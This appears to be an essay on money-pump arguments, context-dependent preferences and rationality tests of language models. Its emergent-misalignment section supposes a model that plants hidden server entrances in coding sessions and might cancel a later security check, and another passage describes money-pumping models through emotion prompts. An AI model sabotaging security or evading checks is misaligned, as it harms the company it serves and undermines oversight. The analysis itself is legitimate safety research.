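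Someone else can still have a reason to change an agent's preferences. Grace conceded that a creature that pays more for red balls on Tuesdays has no obvious reason of its own to change. But suppose the creature works for someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball on any day, and it buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The two could have done better together, so the employer has a reason to change the creature. This conflict is between two agents, and making the creature more coherent would not necessarily resolve it.

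### Being exploitable and meeting an exploiter

Few agents ever meet anyone like the seller of licences, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant to whether their preferences are rational. On his view, preferences that would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on whom it happens to meet.

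Gustafsson also thinks that an agent that has to revise its preferences to escape a pump has conceded that they were irrational, so that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He would be more worried if otherwise rational people refused to revise their preferences and let others pump them indefinitely, because that would suggest they saw nothing wrong with those preferences.

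The year-end agent concedes less. By adopting a fixed weight, it concedes that it should not have ranked the final licence separately in each session, but not that either ranking was mistaken. It can keep both rankings for everything that ends with the session.

To predict what an agent will become, rather than judge whether it is rational, we need to know how often it will meet exploiters. AI Impacts lists four conditions under which the prospect of loss would lead an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the problem, the chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, the loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. If a seller of locks took 1 credit in one session out of a hundred, and settling the conflict took effort worth 20 credits, settling it would be worthwhile only for an agent that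 expected more than 2,000 further sessions.

The missing exchange rate is more pressing on this test, because badly timed renewal dates are enough to cause the loss. Grace gives everyday examples of waste without an exploiter, such as two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat, or a company that cycles through three chief executives who each undo the last one's policies. She also mentions that agents might become more coherent without reforming themselves, either because their makers design or select them for coherence or because coherent agents do better in competition.

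Grace does not claim to know how strong these forces are. She observes that they have not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still make Allais's choices. But she warns against inferring too much from this, since well-designed computers have done things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer.

An incoherent agent may have no reason, by its own standards, to change, and Grace leaves that question open. Mr. S. ends up $60 poorer with the contract he started with, which he thinks is bad, but he got there through three swaps, each of which he thought was good. His preferences support concluding that the swaps were mistakes, but they also support concluding, as AI Impacts suggests an agent might, that losing the money was good after all.

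The year-end agent is in a better position, because its two rankings agree that keeping B is better than returning to B with fewer credits. It can therefore criticise its own behaviour without first deciding which ranking is right. However, this agreement supports only changes that both rankings favour, and which changes those are depends on what the agent would otherwise do.

If the short-sighted agent makes all ten swaps, it ends with B and 10 fewer credits, which is worth −10 while coding and −7 while writing. Keeping B throughout is worth 0 and 3, and paying once for A and keeping it is worth 2 and −1, so either settlement is better than the ten swaps by both rankings. The agent with foresight buys the lock and ends with A and 1 credit less, which is worth 2 and −1. Keeping A for free is better by both rankings, at 3 and 0, but settling on B is worse by the coding ranking, at 0. The agent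 that can already protect A therefore has a reason to settle on A that both rankings support, but no such reason to settle on B.

### Whether capable agents become maximisers

In 2023, the LessWrong writer DragonGod argued in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* that much work on AI risk had assumed the wrong type of agent. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states", and doubted that deep learning would produce such a system. No animal seems to work like this. Fear, play and friendship helped the ancestors of mammals to survive and reproduce, but mammals now seem to value these things for their own sake. Selection for reproductive fitness alone produced animals with many values, which different situations activate. DragonGod labelled all of this low-confidence speculation and asked for experiments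 on whether systems become more coherent with longer training.

The mammal example is good evidence that a selection process need not make its own criterion the agent's goal. It is weaker evidence against stable trade-offs, because a creature that values play, friendship and safety might still exchange them at a constant rate, and would then maximise a utility function with three terms.

A commenter replied that five things could all be true.

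- Goal-directed behaviour is natural and likely in the AI agents that people will build.
- In agents that learn, it takes the form of contextual influences on decisions.
- Such agents become more coherent as these influences stop getting in each other's way.
- They tend to resolve explicit conflicts over time, at least about what they currently care about most.
- They still have no need or wish to become utility maximisers globally, because that would mean modifying themselves in ways that conflict with their present preferences.

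This reply fits the storage-plan example well. Once the agent settles on A and Q, its choices when coding and when writing no longer undo each other, and it keeps its other values in both contexts. An agent that gives the two rankings equal weight would do worse by its writing ranking if it used its coding ranking for every choice, so it has no reason to simplify itself that far. DragonGod made a related point by asking a critic whether he would take a pill that turned him into the maximiser of one simple utility function.

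The last of the five points needs a qualification. A single utility function may fit an agent that has settled every conflict about lasting things at a stable rate and can also compare what happens within its different sessions, provided that outcomes can include the kind of session. The agent is then a global maximiser in the sense of the representation theorems, but not in DragonGod's sense if "states" leave out the session. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how simple the function has to be.

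Another commenter objected that agents with many contextual values could build maximisers without changing themselves, just as humans are building AI systems quite unlike themselves. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable system directly, and that the search processes people must use instead, such as training, do not produce utility maximisers. The commenter replied that for this answer to hold, building a maximiser would have to remain impossible even for someone determined to do it, which seems false because one can always put a mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal.

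The commenter seems right about what is possible, but conflicts between an agent's contexts affect whether it would want to build such a machine. If the year-end agent built a maximiser in a coding session, it would give the machine the goal of ending the year with A. In the next writing session, it would want to dismantle the machine or build a second one to end the year with B. Two powerful machines working against each other would waste far more than a few credits. An agent that delegates decisions about lasting things therefore has a stronger reason to settle its conflicts first, and the weight it chooses will matter more.

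### Coherence and capability in 2026

Another dispute is about whether AI systems in fact become more coherent as they become more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of language models into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

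Incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance).

If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 1, its incoherence is 0. If it answers 1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average answer is correct, and its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested models that were at the frontier in summer 2025 on science questions, software tasks and safety evaluations. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from variance. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimiser, bias shrank much faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal, although they still worry about bad goals that training rewards.

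*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the same forum as DragonGod's, objected that the definition would count a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost completely incoherent, although it is almost always right, and would count a rock as coherent. The post also argued that the research more or less assumes that a model will not scheme against its developers.

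The objection is fair about the word "coherent". The measure also misses the conflicts that matter for exploitation. The year-end agent chooses A every time it gets the same coding prompt and B every time it gets the same writing prompt. It shows no variance, so any error it makes counts as bias, and its measured incoherence is 0 even while it pays for swap after swap. A model with a lot of variance may have a single ranking and follow it badly, like the shopper who sometimes picks up the wrong carton. So these results don't show whether capable models settle conflicts between contexts.

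Longer work should put some pressure on a model to settle conflicts between its preferences in different contexts. A model that builds one program over many sessions makes decisions with lasting effects in each of them, and it will waste effort if its testing sessions remove what its design sessions add. There is much less to undo when the model answers one question per conversation. The pressure depends on how long the results last and how many contexts affect them, and only indirectly on how intelligent the model is.

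### Misbehaviour in one kind of task

Training a model on narrow bad examples can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* recounts the original case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Developers can mix in harmless data, train on harmless data afterwards, or add a prompt to the bad examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable in that setting. These measures can leave a model that misbehaves only when something in the context triggers it.

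Suppose a model misbehaves only in coding sessions. What coherence requires of it depends on what its aim is about. Its aim might simply be for the program it is working on to contain a flaw. This aim, like the wish for rhyming comments, is about what happens in the session. As long as the model has no preferences about that program in other contexts, it loses nothing by keeping the aim, so it has no reason to drop it or extend it to other tasks.

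Alternatively, in coding sessions the model might want its company's servers to have a hidden entrance at the end of the year, while in maintenance sessions it wants them to be secure. It spends two hours creating the entrance in one session and two hours removing it in the next. The servers end up as they were and four hours of work are gone, which is worse by both rankings than leaving the servers alone. This model does have a reason to settle the conflict. It could stop creating entrances, which would save all four hours, or stop removing them, which would save two. Neither settlement is dominated, so coherence alone does not determine whether the harmful aim disappears or spreads to every kind of session.

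The aim might also spread in part. If the coding ranking gives most weight to access to one server and the maintenance ranking gives most weight to all the others, the settlement that corresponds to A and Q leaves one entrance open, and the model protects it in every session. The settlement also depends on what the model would do without one. If the model can already hide the entrance from its own later sessions with some effort, then leaving the entrance open and saving that effort may be better by both rankings, while closing it would be worse by the coding ranking.

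Emergent misalignment spreads during training, and nothing suggests that the model is settling a conflict to avoid waste, so it should not be treated as an example of this process. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona latent in the model, others that the model picks up the intent or context that the data implies, and others that the cause lies in the training process.

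Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. These findings suggest that what a model was like before the training affects where misbehaviour appears, and they give no sign of a bargain between contexts.

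A developer who sees a model write insecure code in coding sessions cannot tell from the code alone whether the model cares only about the program in front of it or wants the vulnerability to last, because either aim could produce that code. An offer about a later session would be more informative, as it was with the two licences. During a coding session, the developer could let the model decide whether next month's maintenance session will include a security check. Only the second aim would give the model a reason to cancel the check.

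## Experiments on people and language models

Psychologists and economists have long tested whether people's choices are consistent, and some have taken money from participants whose choices were not. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. These experiments bear on the dispute over context-indexed preferences only when they vary something the chooser could reasonably care about. A person who chooses differently at a party than at a weekday lunch may care about the occasion. But if the choice reverses when two options swap places on the page, the experiment has found a mistake, since nobody will defend that reversal.

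### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments that used pairs of bets. For example, a safe bet might offer a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1, while a long shot offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people pick the safe bet when choosing between the two, but put a higher price on the long shot when they value each bet separately. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

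The usual pricing method gives people a reason to state their true price. The participant names the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise she plays it. Suppose the bet is worth $3 to her. If she names $4, she may miss an offer of $3.50, and if she names $2, she may have to sell for $2.50.

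Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the first such experiments in 1971. With imaginary payoffs, participants chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. With real payoffs, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Random mistakes alone would probably not favor one direction so strongly. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

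The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, 1979). They paid one group a flat $7 and let the other play for real money. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% of the first group and 70% of the second put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Grether and Plott concluded that incentives had made the effect stronger. Braga points out that as a share of all choices these reversals fell slightly, from 29.0% to 26.4%, because fewer people in the second group chose the safe bet.

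Economists still disagree about how much of the evidence on preference reversals needs explaining. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined existing data. They found that when incentives reward truthful answers, a model in which people have stable preferences but make random errors when choosing fits the results as well as any model could.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that the task changes what people attend to. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it down for the odds, but not far enough, so she prices long shots too high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. If this is right, people have one ranking for choosing and another for pricing, although the outcome, playing a particular bet, is the same in both. Braga allows that people may care about the procedure, in which case the procedure belongs in the description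 of the outcome. But it is hard to see why anyone would want a long shot more because she had been asked to price it. The participants are therefore much like the year-end agent, whose ranking depends on a context it does not care about.

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in the early 1980s, offers a rival explanation that does not involve context. It allows a person to prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $3.80, and $3.80 to the safe bet. Such a person has a cycle within one ranking, like Mr. S., and would also show preference reversal.

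The form of a question matters outside gambling too. In an Israeli study from 1988, participants compared two road-safety programmes. One would cut yearly deaths from about 600 to 500 for $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% picked the more expensive programme. Other participants filled in a missing cost that would make the two equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% preferred the more expensive one. Braga is cautious about such results because the answers had no consequences and the questions were not always clear. Even so, being asked to choose rather than to fill in a cost is no reason to value lives more.

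### Taking money from people who reverse

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3. She is then $2 poorer and has no bet, and he can repeat the trades.

This pump assumes that she would buy the long shot at the price she asked when selling it. People commonly demand more to sell something than they would pay for it. If she would pay only $2.50 for the long shot, the experimenter would lose 50 cents a round.

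Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985) was an early study in this line. Braga notes that it focused mainly on the total number of inconsistencies and did not separate them by direction. The total alone cannot be used to tell whether the inconsistencies reflect a systematic difference between choosing and pricing or random error.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) forced participants to make the losing trades that their answers implied. The experiment shows how people respond to such losses, but not whether they would have made the trades freely. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that when participants lost money on each reversal, they quickly learned to give answers that nobody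 could exploit, and also avoided reversals with new pairs of bets.

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that when people learned to avoid preference reversals, the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no money was at stake. In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren taught people about money pumps through made-up examples and found the same effects, so people could learn to avoid reversals without losing real money.

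Participants mostly changed their prices, not their choices. Cherry and colleagues found that people stopped reversing by lowering the values they stated, and Loomes and colleagues report that they mainly changed the price of the long shot. The threat of loss does not explain why they made this change, because choosing the long shot or raising the price of the safe bet would have protected them just as well.

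One explanation is that people came to see their high prices as mistakes. If so, they were correcting an error, not compromising between two sets of values. They may also have learned a cruder rule, to name low prices for anything unlikely to pay. The follow-up gives this second explanation some support, because people who had learned about money pumps also put lower values on unlikely prizes that were not part of any pair. Neither explanation suggests that someone whose values really differ between two contexts would give up one set as easily.

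Loomes and colleagues also ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited inconsistent answers. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversal did not. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993), an earlier study of repeated markets, found that reversals became somewhat less common and less concentrated in one direction. But sellers' prices followed the market prices they had already seen. The market price in these auctions was lower than the typical seller's asking price, so sellers who copied it lowered their prices, probably most of all for long shots, where the right price is harder to judge. That could reduce reversals without making anyone's preferences more consistent.

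People rarely get the kind of lesson in ordinary life that Chu and Chu's participants received. Loomes and colleagues think that transparent money pumps are rare outside confidence tricks, and that people avoid those more by simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by having consistent preferences. Someone who followed that rule would not buy from the seller of licences, even if their preferences were inconsistent.

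### Whether predicting words makes a model exploitable

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are exploitable by design. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose it always outputs the most likely word, and that its probabilities for answers about three options reflect the following distribution over rankings.

| Ranking | Probability |
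|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0.4 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 0.2 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0.2 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 0.2 |

Asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so it picks A. It also gives B a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 against C, and C a probability of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 against A, so it picks B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle, although every ranking in the table is transitive. Majority votes can form cycles for the same reason. If the model would pay a little for each swap, a trader can use the cycle as a money pump.

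The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different questions could all come from one such table, that they are spread over enough rankings, and that each question comes in a separate conversation.

Spreading probability over several rankings does not by itself produce a cycle. Suppose a model always outputs the likeliest word and gives 0.4 to A ≻ B ≻ C, 0.3 to B ≻ A ≻ C and 0.3 to B ≻ C ≻ A. It picks B over A, A over C and B over C, which is transitive. Goldstein acknowledges that much depends on how far the rankings agree, so the word "guaranteed" in his abstract is too strong for a model of this kind.

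Chatbots usually draw their answers at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A chatbot may therefore pay to swap A for B and later pay to swap back, but how much it loses depends on how often it picks the less likely answer. If it does so one time in a hundred, a trader needs about a hundred offers to collect each pair of fees.

Goldstein expects the probabilities to stay spread out because human writing is varied and because training penalises extreme predictions. These reasons apply to a model learning to imitate text, but developers then train most chatbots further by reinforcement, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Goldstein calls this further training irrelevant in a footnote, but it weakens the premise. Once a model has learned which answer earns the reward, giving that answer a probability close to 1 doesn't reduce the reward, unless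 the developer adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The architecture allows probabilities this concentrated as well as spread-out ones.

Further training does not guarantee consistency either. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 with the kind of choice experiments designed for people. The models were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further for chat or for following instructions. One would expect nearly the reverse from Goldstein's argument, which applies most directly to models that only predict text.

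Models that write out their reasoning before answering are another difficulty for the argument. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered a small open model, Qwen3-4B, many choices between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning turned on, the model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble when the gamble's average payoff became larger. It still produced its answer by predicting words, but the text it was continuing now included a calculation. Goldstein is right that predicting a likely answer is a different task from finding the best option, but a model can evidently do much of the second task by doing the first.

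Goldstein also describes how a model could avoid a money pump within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers and keep to them, much as a resolute agent keeps to a plan. Goldstein suggests that the agent may then be the conversation and not the underlying model. Two conversations might settle on different rankings, and if both managed the same savings account, they could undo each other's work like the year-end agent's sessions. Goldstein hopes that people could use money pumps to drain a rogue AI of its resources, and adds that short conversations might be safer for this reason. A system that keeps a record of its trades across conversations would be harder to drain.

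In Goldstein's example, the only difference between questions is which option the model turns down. Whether a chooser could care about that depends on the options. This difference is a weak justification for cyclic preferences among sums of money, but a stronger one for Maurice's, because he wants to avoid cowardice.

### Testing the axioms

Tak and colleagues also tested several small open models on the four axioms of expected utility theory.

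- Completeness: the model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then sees the same options in the opposite order. It fails if its choice changes or if it declines to compare them.
- Transitivity: the model compares three options two at a time. In one set, it judges whether it is morally better to tell a lie that saves a life, to tell the truth and let someone die, or to stay silent and let someone die.
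- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery over $30 and $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. It should switch only once.
- Independence: the model's choice between two lotteries should stay the same when both are mixed with a third. In one question, it has a 67% chance of either $30 or $20, and gets $10 otherwise.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more consistently than models that did not, and Tak and colleagues concluded that models that don't reason first often fail even basic requirements. But the tests of continuity and independence reveal little about a model's own preferences, because the prompt tells it to maximise its monetary gain. A failure on these tests shows that the model pursues an assigned goal badly.

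The completeness test varies the order in which the options are listed, which no chooser has a reason to care about. A model that always picks the first option may be choosing by position, so this pattern does not show that it finds the two options incomparable. Extra reasoning that removes this habit corrects a mistake.

In the moral questions, by contrast, a chooser could reasonably care about the rejected option. Staying silent is a failure to rescue someone if a lie would have saved them, but not if the only alternative was an equally deadly truth. If a model's answers to these questions formed a cycle, a defender could split "staying silent" into two outcomes, as Broome did for Maurice's staying at home.

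### Fear, anger and ownership

Tak and colleagues' experiments on emotion come closer to showing preferences that switch with context. They induced emotions either by telling the model in the prompt to act like a frightened or angry person, or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity, without mentioning the emotion in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, a prompt for fear almost eliminated gambling, while a prompt for anger led the model to gamble even when the sure sum was worth more. Changing the internal activity had smaller effects, and the model's choices still depended on average payoffs. Both methods made the models' choices slightly less consistent with the axioms.

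Someone who controls the emotion might profit from such shifts. Suppose an angry model would pay $60 for a ticket with an even chance of $100, and a frightened one would sell it for $20. A user could sell the ticket to the angry model, switch the prompt, and buy it back, earning $40 a round. Tak and colleagues did not try this, but the case has the features that made the year-end agent exploitable, including an item that lasts while its value to the agent changes, and another person who controls when that value changes.

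However, a prompt to act frightened is also an instruction. One sample of a model's reasoning includes the words "the user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear" and then works out what such a person would choose. A single stable aim, to play the part that the user requests, could explain both the frightened and the angry choices. The context would then matter to the model's aim, and losing the money may be part of playing the role well. This explanation does not apply when researchers change the model's internal activity without telling it anything. The effects of that method are smaller than those of the prompts, but they are therefore more informative about whether a shifting preference is incoherent.

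People usually ask more to sell a mug they own than they would pay for one. They miss some good trades as a result, but this does not expose them to a money pump. Surprisingly, all the models that Tak and colleagues tested did the opposite in neutral conditions, naming higher prices as buyers than as sellers. If a model would pay up to $12 for a mug and sell it for as little as $9, a trader can sell the model a mug for $12, buy it back for $9 and repeat.

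The mug is the same whether or not the model already has it, so ownership seems a poor reason for the difference. Tak and colleagues suspected that the models took a sale to mean that the owner wanted to get rid of the item. In Qwen3-4B, describing the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy raised the selling price, but not as high as the buying price. Tak and colleagues also suggested that models trained to be helpful may name a price that is fair to the buyer. If a model wants to be generous to its trading partner, the $3 is closer to a present than to a loss. The models only answered questions about prices. Having them make actual trades, and showing them their losses after each round, would help to tell these explanations apart.

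### Tests that need no correct answers

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes tests that use only a model's own answers. In one, the model repeatedly spends a budget at different prices. For example, with 10 credits each time, it might buy 2 teas and 4 coffees when tea costs 1 credit and coffee costs 2, but 4 teas and 2 coffees when the prices are swapped. Each time it could have bought the other basket for 8 credits, so it appears to prefer each basket to the other. A trader who bought each basket when it cost 8 credits and sold it to the model when it cost 10 would earn 4 credits in total.

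The test doesn't require anyone to judge how much tea the model should want. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function fits a set of purchases like these if and only if they contain no such conflict, including conflicts that run through several baskets. The size of the violation gives a score, which developers could also use as a penalty in training. In a 2023 study that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 in each of four areas of choice, though the tests involved only two goods at a time. As Andrews stresses, a model with terrible values can pass, because the test only checks whether some utility function fits its choices.

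Andrews also reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences, and reduced the problem by processing the models' answers afterwards. This shows that some inconsistencies in models can be exploited. But these models had the same flaw as Mr. S., an intransitive ranking, and an agent's preferences can change with context without being intransitive. Some related work tests beliefs rather than preferences. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found that models on a betting market often bet against their own beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test models' probabilities and find that irrelevant details can make them ten times as incoherent.

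Anyone designing such a test must decide which answers should be consistent with one another, and Andrews gives a practical rule. The tester assigns the model a role, such as a weather forecaster or someone planning for retirement, and checks consistency only within that role. The model must still answer consistently when the same problem is worded differently. This is in effect a principle of individuation, since it allows a change of role, but not a paraphrase, to change what matters. Andrews also mentions a test that allows the value of money to differ between states of the world, so an agent that needs more money in some circumstances could pass it.

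Keeping the role fixed avoids penalizing a model for having different preferences in different roles, but it also misses conflicts between roles. A model might pass every test as a shopper and every test as a retirement planner, yet keep selling as a planner what it bought as a shopper with the same account. To detect this, a tester would have to combine the choices from both roles and include only purchases that last from one role to the next.
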